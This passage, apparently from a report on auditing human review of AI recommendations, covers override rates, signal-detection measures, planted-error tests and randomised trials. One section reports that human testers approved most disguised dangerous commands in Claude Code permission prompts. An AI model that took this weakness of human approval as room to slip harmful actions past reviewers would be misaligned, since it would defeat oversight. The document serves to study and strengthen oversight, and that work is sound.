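If the person's typical error is 20, the system's is 10, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, then *C* is 100 and the best weight is exactly 1. The person's estimate then adds nothing to the system's. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight is 1.33, which goes past the advice because both estimates tend to miss on the same side, the person's by more, so the truth probably lies beyond the system's answer. A researcher who clips such a weight to 1 would be treating a good judgment as a measurement error.

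In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, people weight each source by how precise they think it is, where precision is one divided by the variance. On that assumption, a weight of 0.65 means that participants considered the enterprise AI nearly twice as precise as themselves, but we can't tell from the weight whether they were right.

A reviewer making a yes/no decision can't move partway toward the advice, so the best switch fraction is often 0 or 1. Reviewer D disagrees with the system on 260 claims and never switches, although the system is right on 180 of them. If he can't tell which 180, he should switch every time, which would raise his accuracy from 80% to 90%. Switching in a random 69% of cases, to match how often the system is right, would give him only about 87%. To do better than 90%, he would have to recognise some of the 80 claims he got right. Measuring that ability requires sorting switches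 by whether the advice was right.

### What changes when people answer first

Asking people for a first judgment can change the behaviour an auditor wants to measure. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) list it among the techniques for making people think harder before they see an AI's suggestion. They report that these techniques reduce reliance on AI, sometimes so much that people rely on it too little. An audit that requires first judgments may therefore measure a weight of 0.4 when the weight in ordinary work is higher.

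An office can test for this by requiring a first answer in a random half of cases and comparing the final decisions in the two halves. If reviewers override 10% of recommendations when they have to answer first and 6% when they don't, the requirement is changing decisions. The office might then keep the requirement permanently if most of the extra overrides are correct. It would still need another method to measure how much reviewers rely on the system when they don't have to answer first.

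First answers are also useless if reviewers don't take them seriously. A reviewer in a hurry might enter "grant" for all 1,000 claims just to see the recommendations, and then copy them. Since half the recommendations are denials, she would record 500 disagreements and a switch fraction of 100%, even though she never formed an opinion of her own. Liu and Sinchaisri discouraged this by basing a quarter of each round's score on the first forecast. An office could check whether first answers are more accurate than guessing and whether reviewers opened the file before answering.

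In many workplaces, the recommendation is on the screen when the reviewer opens the case, so there is no first judgment to compare with the final one. Asking her afterwards what she would have decided alone doesn't recover it, because she has already seen the advice. Hiding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, as in the Dane County trial, would show how much seeing recommendations raises agreement with them overall, but not which decisions they changed.

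## Separating justified from unjustified overrides

An override corrects an error if the recommendation was wrong and creates one if it was right. An auditor who knows the right answers can sort every decision into four groups, according to whether the recommendation was right and whether the reviewer followed it. Reviewer A's 1,000 decisions divide as follows:

| | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
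|---|---|---|
| A follows it | 890 | 50 |
| A overrides it | 10 | 50 |

A reaches the right answer by following 890 right recommendations and overriding 50 wrong ones, for a final accuracy of 94.0%. Overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer here because each claim has only two possible answers. If reviewers set amounts of money, they could replace one wrong figure with another, so the auditor would also have to check the replacement.

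The corrective override rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer overrides. The mistaken override rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides.

| Reviewer | Corrective override rate | Mistaken override rate | Difference | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (50 of 100) | 1.1% (10 of 900) | 48.9 points | +40 |
| B | 6% (6 of 100) | 6% (54 of 900) | 0 | −48 |
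| C | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 80% (80 of 100) | 20% (180 of 900) | 60 points | −100 |

A and B have the same plain override rate, but the difference between the corrective and mistaken rates is 48.9 percentage points for A and zero for B.

D has the largest difference and still lowers accuracy, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. He corrects 80 errors by overriding 80% of the wrong recommendations but introduces 180 by overriding 20% of the right ones. In this office, a reviewer improves on the system only if her corrective rate is more than nine times her mistaken rate. A's corrective rate is 45 times her mistaken rate, while D's is only four times his. At the same rates, D would improve on a system that was wrong on more than 20% of claims.

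An office that just wants to know whether its reviewers improve on the system needs to check only their overrides, because approvals leave the system's answer unchanged. An auditor who checked reviewer A's 60 overrides would find 50 corrections and 10 mistakes, a net gain of 40. She would not learn that A had missed another 50 errors, because those are among the 940 approvals.

### How often a reviewer can afford to disagree

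Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what final accuracy is possible at each level of adherence, their term for the agreement rate. A and B both follow 94% of the recommendations of a system that is right 90% of the time. Their accuracy could be anything from 84%, if all 60 overrides were mistaken, to 96%, if all were corrective. Someone who overrides at random can expect B's result:

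0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.852

A reviewer who overrides too often can't improve on the system, however good her judgment. The office's system makes 100 errors, so anyone who overrides more than 200 recommendations must override more than 100 correct ones, and so introduces more errors than she corrects. D overrides 260, so his accuracy can be at most 84%. In general, if a share *p* of recommendations is correct, a reviewer must follow more than a share 2*p* − 1 of them to improve on the system. That threshold is 80% for a system with 90% accuracy and 40% for one with 70%.

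Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score, *Q*, which runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at the reviewer's level of adherence to 1 for the best. A scores 0.83, D 0.80 and B 0.10. A and D score nearly the same, even though A adds 40 correct decisions and D removes 100, because *Q* measures different things depending on the number of overrides. A makes fewer overrides than there are errors, so A's score is the share of overrides that are corrective (50 of 60). D makes more overrides than there are errors, so his score is the share of errors that he catches (80 of 100). An auditor should therefore compare *Q* only between reviewers who follow similar shares of recommendations.

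### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell right advice from wrong (her sensitivity) and how readily she follows advice in general (her bias). It assumes that each recommendation gives her an impression of how sound it is, and that she follows the recommendation if this impression is above a certain cut-off. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but some wrong ones look sound and some right ones look doubtful.

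Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculate both quantities from two rates. *H* is the share of right advice that people follow, and *F* is the share of wrong advice that they follow:

sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of zero means the person can't tell right advice from wrong. A negative bias means she tends to follow advice, and a positive bias means she tends to reject it.

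For the invented reviewers, the formulas give A a sensitivity of 2.29 and a bias of −1.14. B has a sensitivity of 0, and D has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a bias of 0. A ranks above D on sensitivity, although D had the larger difference between override rates. If D became more willing to follow advice and overrode only 1.1% of right recommendations, as A does, then under this model he would catch 27% of the errors, while A catches 50%.

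D's main problem is his bias. If he kept the same sensitivity but chose the best cut-off for this office, he would override about 46 recommendations, 32 of them wrong, and reach 91.8% accuracy. His manager could tell him to save his overrides for the claims he is surest about. That advice would not help B, who cannot tell which recommendations are wrong and would need better training or information.

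The formulas fail for C because *z*(100%) is infinite. Analysts often correct for this by adding half a case to each of the four cells. This would give C a sensitivity of about 0.68, but only because half a case is a larger share of 100 wrong recommendations than of 900 right ones. The raw counts are safer for a reviewer who never overrides.

Berger and colleagues apply the formulas only to cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. D never switches to the AI's answer, so by their measure he shows no ability to judge advice. The 1.68 reflects his skill at deciding claims for himself.

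In an analysis of ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. They were right in roughly 52% of disagreements, and would have been right in about 62% if they had always sided with the AI.

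These people overrode the AI too often. But several of the studies asked participants for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice, which can itself make people rely on the AI less.

### Mistaken overrides of car prices

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether the prices in online listings were reasonable or too high. An AI system advised them on each car, and the researchers chose the listings so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%.

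About two-thirds of the overrides were therefore mistakes, slightly better than the three-quarters expected from random overriding. Participants overrode 39% of wrong advice and 28% of right advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but far too little to justify so many overrides. Their final accuracy was about 64%, and they would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice.

Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, or a written explanation, or both. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the overall verdict alone to 66.9% with all the extra information, even though the share of wrong advice that participants overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The share of right advice they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%. Participants who saw all the extra information were more willing to follow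 a system that was more accurate than they were, but they were little better or worse at judging when it was right.

Showing the two verdicts separately made a difference only when they agreed. On those listings, it reduced the share of wrong advice that participants overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%, even though the researchers had made sure that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed. Participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that agreement didn't make the advice more accurate. Professionals who see the results of their decisions might notice this.

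### Scores for appropriate reliance

Many researchers summarise these results in a single score for "appropriate reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) quotes a common definition, the "ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". It reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and finds no agreement on how to measure it.

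Mishra and colleagues count every correct final decision as appropriate reliance, so their score is the same as accuracy. By that measure, Reviewer C, who examines no claims, scores 90% and beats Reviewer D.

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, use a stricter definition. They combined results from six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy videos, with more than 300 medical professionals. Each one made a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then made a final diagnosis. The researchers describe each case with three digits, for the first diagnosis, the AI's opinion and the final diagnosis, writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong. *N*₀₁₁, for example, is the number of cases in which the doctor was wrong, the AI was right and the doctor switched. Their score is

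appropriate reliance = (*N*₀₁₁ + *N*₁₀₁ + *N*₀₀₁ + *N*₀₀₀↓ + *N*₁₁₁↑) / *N*

The first three terms count cases where the doctor adopted correct advice, resisted wrong advice, or corrected an error that she and the AI had both made. The arrows stand for changes in confidence. When all three answers were wrong, the case counts only if the doctor became less confident, and when all three were right, it counts only if she became more confident.

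The pooled score was 0.28, and Cabitza and colleagues suggest treating anything below 0.30 as poor. But the formula makes high scores hard to reach, so 0.28 doesn't mean that doctors handled 72% of cases badly. The AI contradicted the first diagnosis in only 27% of cases. A doctor who resolved all of those disagreements correctly would score about 0.27 if her confidence never changed and she corrected none of the errors she shared with the AI. In the pooled results, doctors' accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points with the AI's help, although the paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.

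Their other figures are easier to interpret. Doctors switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, ranging from 13% for knee scans to 44% for spinal X-rays. They failed to adopt correct advice more often than they gave up a correct diagnosis for wrong advice. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern in the datasets they analysed.

Two of the same researchers also worked on *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues), which covers 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. It defines an AI's influence as the capacity of its output to change a user's mind, including the user's confidence. Clinicians agreed with the AI in up to 81% of cases, but the paper's influence index peaked at 0.27, for X-rays.

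Campagner and colleagues again define appropriate reliance as the share of all recommendations that the user rightly trusted or rightly distrusted. They add a version that compares the score with an expected value, *E*:

adjusted score = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) / (1 − *E*)

The adjusted score is 0 when users do no better than expected and 1 when they rely on the AI perfectly, which gives it a clearer baseline. But the diagnostic settings are largely the same as those in *Calibrating Reliance*, so the results do not independently confirm that paper's findings.

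### When nobody knows the right answer

The main objection to all these measures is that someone must know which recommendations were wrong. If an office could easily find this out for every claim, it would have little need for the AI or the reviewer. But it can examine a sample much more carefully than its daily work allows. Mishra and colleagues had three independent car experts judge the listings without seeing the AI's advice. Experts who see the advice may repeat its errors, and the auditor would then record those errors as right answers.

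Suppose an auditor has experts check all 60 of A's overrides and a random 94 of the 940 approvals. She can expect to find five wrong approvals in the sample. Scaling these up to 50 would give her the true corrective override rate of 50%. If the sample contained three wrong approvals, her estimate would be 63%, and if it contained eight, 38%. A precise estimate requires a large sample because missed errors are rare among approvals. An auditor who plants known errors, as the next section describes, doesn't have to search for them.

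Even good experts make mistakes, and a few mistakes can greatly distort the measured override rate. If the experts misjudged a random 5% of the 1,000 claims, they would label 45 right recommendations as wrong and five wrong ones as right. The auditor would then count 140 wrong recommendations, of which A had overridden about 48, so A's corrective override rate would appear to be 34% instead of 50%. The auditor can reduce this error by having a second group of experts recheck every recommendation that the first group calls wrong.

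Where experts disagree, the auditor can count an override as partly corrective and partly mistaken. If two of three experts would grant a claim that the AI recommended denying, an override counts as two-thirds corrective and one-third mistaken. She should also report the rates separately for unanimous and disputed cases. Excluding disputed cases would make the rates more reliable, but they would then describe only the claims on which experts agree. When experts are evenly split, it makes little sense to call either decision an error, and the auditor can only judge whether the reviewer considered the relevant evidence.

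Predictions raise a different difficulty because a sensible recommendation can turn out badly. If one in ten borrowers with a certain record defaults, recommending a loan to all ten may be right even though one of them won't repay. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but knows, for each case, how likely the AI and the person are to be right. This comparison doesn't penalize a loan officer for bad luck, but it requires estimating those probabilities from past cases with known outcomes.

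Selective labels can leave too few such cases. A lender can count the AI's wrong refusals that an officer corrected, because those borrowers repaid, but not the wrong refusals she accepted, because those applicants never received loans. To calculate her corrective override rate, the lender would have to ask experts to reassess a sample of the refused applications, or grant some of those loans and see who repays.

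## Planting known errors to test reviewers

Careful review and rubber-stamping look the same when the system is right. To tell them apart, an auditor needs cases in which the recommendation is wrong. The system's own mistakes may be rare and hard to find, so she can plant seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations used to test whether the reviewer catches them. If the invented office's system had been right on all 1,000 claims and an auditor had reversed 50 of its recommendations, Reviewer C would have approved all 50, but a careful reviewer would have stopped many of them.

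### Running the test

The auditor starts with claims that experts have already decided, so that she knows the right answers, and reverses the recommendation on some of them. A competent reviewer should be able to detect each error from the file. A denial for a missing payslip is a fair test if the payslip is on page 12 of the file, but not if the only evidence against the denial is in another department's records. If the system explains its recommendations, the auditor also has to write a plausible explanation for each wrong one. She then mixes the errors into the ordinary queue at random and at a known rate, such as one claim in 50.

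No planted error should affect a claimant. The software has to hold every decision on a claim with a planted error, and if the claim is live, someone must then decide it using the genuine recommendation.

A reviewer who rejects every recommendation will catch every planted error, so a high catch rate alone is weak evidence of good judgment. The auditor should also measure how often each reviewer overrides correct recommendations on similar claims, which would show that Reviewer B's catches were luck.

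The same reviewers should also decide some of these claims without a recommendation. Suppose Reviewer A catches half the planted errors. If she gets 85% of such claims right on her own, the wrong recommendations lower her accuracy by 35 percentage points. If she gets only 55% right on her own, she would have made most of her mistakes anyway, and she needs training or better files more than a reminder to pay attention. She might remember a claim she has already seen, so the auditor should randomly split the claims into two sets and show her one set with wrong recommendations and the other with none.

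### Dangerous commands in Claude Code

Anthropic published the largest recent test of this kind in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

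Testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The 95% interval, which accounts only for chance in who took part, is about 11.5% to 15.7%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through the automated classifier it was introducing to replace manual approval. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

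The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue or habit, but it compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If hasty testers tended to get through more prompts before the dangerous one appeared, testers who saw it late would have done worse even if nobody's attention had declined.

The study also lacks the two comparisons described above. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, or whether they could have recognised the dangerous ones if asked directly. If the testers rejected 3% of harmless commands, as Claude Code's users do with prompts overall, then catching 13.6% of the dangerous ones shows some attention, but if they rejected 13%, it shows none.

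The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may reasonably worry less about a command that can only damage a test environment. Anthropic had an interest in the result, as it did with its approval figures. The study is good evidence that these prompts stop few dangerous commands when the person approving them has little to lose, but much weaker evidence about how the prompts work for an engineer protecting her own company's database.

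### Feeling careful and catching errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking reviewers how carefully they check, or recording what they do, can substitute for planting errors. It distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the AI's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as inspecting code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the planted defect.

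Thirty-six people each completed six short Python programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. Two of each person's tasks had correct code. Two had a "silent" defect, which the automatic checks supplied with the task did not detect, and two had a "blatant" defect, which the checks did detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, nearly a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

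Visible activity was no guarantee either. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, whereas entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
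|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. An auditor who counted any extra check as oversight would have passed 65 of the 71 tasks, more than twice the number in which the participant fixed the defect. In five tasks, the participant had the evidence on screen but didn't see what it meant.

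Time spent on a task was a better indicator of whether participants caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish catches from misses.

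The 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Participants caught 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors in a task about merging overlapping class times. An office that planted only one of these types could badly misjudge its reviewers. Auditors should therefore report catch rates for each type of error, and choose types that resemble the mistakes the system makes.

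### How many errors to plant

If a reviewer's true catch rate is *p* and the auditor plants *n* errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 50 planted errors and a true catch rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Reviewer A could score 38% in one test and 62% in the next without changing how she works. The margin falls to about 7 points with 200 errors and 5 points with 400. Comparing two reviewers is harder because both scores are uncertain. With 50 errors each, the margin on the difference is about 20 points.

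An office that wants only an overall rate can pool its reviewers' results, but the margin-of-error formula counts every error as a separate test. If 50 errors go to five reviewers, and each reviewer catches nearly all or nearly none of theirs, the office has the equivalent of about five independent tests, and the true margin is much wider than the formula gives. Anthropic avoided this problem by giving each tester one error, but this meant it learned almost nothing about any individual.

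Airports have much more experience of testing individuals. In threat image projection, software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, she examines the bag again without the inserted image. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

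They found that a screener needed about 100 tests for her score to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For results with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 tests per screener in each half-year. A benefits office that planted an error in one claim out of 50 would need 10,700 claims per reviewer to reach 214 tests. Most offices will therefore learn more about their review process as a whole than about individual reviewers.

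Screeners' scores on planted threats also predicted how well they caught real objects. The airport sent people through its checkpoints with prohibited items in their baggage, and screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener whose score on the inserted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But screeners caught a larger share of inserted images than of real items, so an office can rely on planted errors more for comparing groups or years than for estimating how many genuine errors get through.

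### Rare errors and recognisable tests

People are worse at spotting things that seldom appear. Airports insert threats partly for this reason, since a screener might otherwise work for years without seeing a bomb. But inserting threats makes them more common, which changes the detection rate the test is meant to measure. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of images contained an inserted threat, far more than the share of bags with a real one. The effect should be smaller in the invented office, where 10% of recommendations are already wrong and planting errors in another 2% would hardly change what reviewers expect. If a system errs once in 1,000 cases, the same 2% would make errors about 20 times as common, and reviewers might be much more alert during the test than after it.

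Feedback changes behaviour too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to run extra checks, but they chose better where to run them. The alertness that follows a visible failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

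Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 inserted threats. About a third looked wrong. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it placed the threat in a bag.

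A screener who looks for these flaws could score well and still miss a real gun. Familiarity with the test images may also raise scores without improving detection. Buser and colleagues found that the average score at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from seeing the same images again. Screeners also became harder to tell apart as more of them approached a perfect score, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189.

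In an office, reviewers might recognize a planted error by an odd claim number or an explanation that reads differently from the system's usual ones. The auditor can check for this by showing a separate group of reviewers a mixture of planted and genuine errors and asking which were planted. If they do better than guessing, she needs more convincing errors.

### Harm and deception

Some errors are too dangerous to plant in live cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that displayed a risk score from 1 to 20 and marked the highest-risk cases as "mandatory" investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. A software fault then corrupted some of the tool's inputs, so staff saw wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*,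 De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as an accidental test. They say that a randomised field trial would not have been ethically feasible.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases marked mandatory, compared with 57% of those that the fault had marked by mistake. They also seemed to notice when the tool understated a risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Staff could still hear the caller's account and look up the correct records, so they had the means to catch these errors.

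Accidental errors are a weaker test than planted ones because they aren't assigned to cases at random. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that the characteristics of a case partly predicted whether its score was wrong, in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Cases with understated scores may have sounded more serious on the phone, and staff could then have investigated them without noticing anything odd about the score.

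The later paper still found strong evidence that staff did not blindly follow scores that were too low. Its results were less reassuring for mistaken mandatory marks, which may have led staff to open needless investigations. But it had only 41 such cases, so the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and the difference between 57% and 66% could be chance. A "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the tool should have displayed, whether or not it was wrong about the child.

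An office that can't risk planting errors in live cases can use invented cases, or closed ones with the names changed. Reviewing these still takes time away from real cases. A hotline worker who spends ten minutes on an invented call, for example, can't answer a real one during that time.

Planted errors also deceive the reviewers, and the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, accepts some deception of this kind. *Human review*, its guidance on checking AI decisions, lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as an option for organisations to consider. It describes providing this information "if the human disagrees with the AI". That would test whether reviewers stick to an objection, but an office worried about rubber-stamping also needs to test whether they raise one in the first place.

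Managers can reduce the deception by telling staff that some recommendations will be deliberate errors, without saying which. Airport screeners, for example, know that images are inserted to monitor their performance. A warning may make reviewers more careful, so a single announced test will probably overstate how well they usually check. This matters less if the office plants errors permanently, because reviewers then always work under test conditions.

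## Randomising the recommendation

An office can measure how much an AI system's recommendations change decisions, even if the office doesn't know which recommendations are right. It can show the recommendation in a random half of cases and withhold it in the rest, or choose at random whether the reviewer sees "grant" or "deny". Random assignment makes the two groups similar, so any difference in decisions beyond sampling error comes from the recommendation.

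These experiments can give very different results for the same person. Suppose a reviewer copies every recommendation she sees, but would have reached the same answer alone in 90% of cases. Showing her the recommendations raises her agreement with them only from 90% to 100%. If the office instead varied what the recommendations said, she would grant every claim marked "grant" and deny every claim marked "deny", so the recommendation would determine all her decisions. Withholding recommendations shows what would change if the office switched the system off, while varying them shows how far reviewers would follow the system if it went wrong.

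### Varying what the AI recommends

Suppose an office takes 1,000 closed claims, marks a random half "grant" and the other half "deny", and has its reviewers decide them all again. They grant 80% of the claims marked "grant" and 30% of those marked "deny". There are four ways a reviewer could respond to the two possible recommendations on a claim:

| Response | If the AI recommends granting | If the AI recommends denying | Share of claims |
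|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI | Grant | Deny | 50% |
| Grants regardless | Grant | Grant | 30% |
| Denies regardless | Deny | Deny | 20% |
| Does the opposite | Deny | Grant | 0% (assumed) |

The shares depend on the assumption that no reviewer does the opposite of what the AI recommends. Reviewers who grant a claim marked "deny" would then have granted it either way, which accounts for 30% of claims. Reviewers who deny a claim marked "grant" would have denied it either way, which accounts for 20%. In the remaining 50%, the decision follows the AI. This 50% is the counterfactual sensitivity of the decisions to the recommendation, meaning how often the decision would change if only the recommendation changed. With 500 claims in each half, its 95% margin of error is about five points.

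The assumption can fail. A reviewer who distrusts the system might search claims marked "grant" for reasons to refuse, and claims marked "deny" for reasons to pay. Let *c* be the percentage of claims on which reviewers would do the opposite. The other shares are then

follows the AI = 50 + *c*

grants regardless = 30 − *c*

denies regardless = 20 − *c*

No share can be negative, so *c* is at most 20. Without the assumption, the office can say that reviewers follow the AI on 50% to 70% of claims, and that 10% to 50% of decisions don't depend on the recommendation.

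Separating the claims by type can narrow these ranges. Suppose half the claims are simple, and reviewers grant 100% of the simple claims marked "grant" and 40% of those marked "deny". For complex claims, the rates are 60% and 20%. The averages are still 80% and 30%, but there can't be any simple claims on which reviewers would do the opposite of whatever the AI recommends, because they grant every simple claim marked "grant". They could do so on at most 20% of complex claims, or 10% of all claims, so the share of claims on which reviewers follow the AI is now between 50% and 60%.

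The invented office's four reviewers would produce very different results, assuming that they treat these artificial recommendations as they treat the system's real ones:

| Reviewer | Granted when marked "grant" | Granted when marked "deny" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 26% | 49 points |
| B | 94% | 6% | 88 points |
| C | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| D | 50% | 50% | 0 |

By this measure, D has complete control over his decisions and A has control over about half of hers. Yet A's final accuracy in the office's ordinary work is 94% and D's is 80%. If the recommendation doesn't affect a decision, the person determined it, but she may have determined it badly. The 30% of claims that reviewers grant regardless of the recommendation could be the ones with the strongest evidence, or the ones with the most sympathetic letters. B decides about 12% of claims regardless of the recommendation,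 and she picks those claims at random.

The overall figure, like an average weight of advice, can hide a split between staff who copy the AI and staff who ignore it. The office therefore needs enough claims to calculate the figure for each reviewer.

Varying the content of live recommendations could harm claimants, just as planting errors could. Using closed claims avoids that harm, but a recommendation chosen at random is right only half the time, and reviewers used to a system with 90% accuracy may notice and stop trusting it. The office could make this less likely by reversing only a small random share of recommendations, though it would need many more claims for the same precision. It could also use only borderline claims, where either recommendation looks plausible, but the result would then describe only those claims, on which people probably defer more than usual.

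### Showing and withholding a risk assessment

Courts can't safely give judges reversed recommendations about real defendants, but they can withhold a recommendation. In the Dane County trial discussed earlier, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial's design. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived. In even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge a printout from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that an arrestee will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The printout also gave the arrestee's age and criminal history, and a recommendation calculated mainly from the scores by a fixed formula. In odd-numbered cases, the judge received no printout. Only the clerk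 knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not time a case to obtain or avoid the PSA.

The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added information about the arrestee's job or family. Court staff ran the trial for about 30 months from mid-2017. The published results cover 1,891 first arrests from its first year, 948 with the printout and 943 without.

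Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had little effect on the judge's decisions on average. The judge required cash bail in 25.6% of cases with the printout and 25.2% without. This seems to conflict with the rise in agreement, but the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published from the same trial explain it:

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail without printout | Cash bail with printout | Change |
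|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) | +8.3 points |
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) | −3.4 points |

The judge became harsher when the PSA recommended cash bail and somewhat more lenient when it recommended a signature bond, although the second change is small enough to be due to chance. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so an auditor who compared only the overall rates of cash bail would have concluded that the PSA had no influence.

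Showing the recommendation removed about a fifth of the judge's disagreements with it. This is a net figure, so the judge may have moved towards the recommendation in more than 5.6% of cases and away from it in others. It also doesn't measure how the judge's decisions would have changed if the PSA had recommended the opposite, and that change could be much larger.

### Accuracy when some outcomes are missing

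Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the PSA made the judge's decisions more accurate. They count a signature bond as a mistake if the arrestee then misses court or commits a new crime. They count cash bail as a mistake if the arrestee would have done neither on a signature bond. Court records show mistaken signature bonds but not mistaken cash bail, because of the selective labels problem.

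Randomisation solves part of it. The groups with and without the printout should contain the same share of arrestees who would behave well on a signature bond. The judge gives each of these people either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is a mistake. If the share correctly given a signature bond rises by one point, the share mistakenly given cash bail must therefore fall by one point, even though nobody can count the mistakes directly:

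change in mistaken cash bail = −(change in correct signature bonds)

In the raw counts for new crimes, 22.4% of all arrestees received a signature bond and committed a new crime when there was no printout, and 52.4% received one and did not. With the printout, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. Mistaken signature bonds therefore fell by 1.1 points and mistaken cash bail by 0.7, so total mistakes fell by a little under two points. The 95% margin of error is about seven points either way, so this could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between the arrestees and found no significant change for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, though they could have failed to detect a small improvement.

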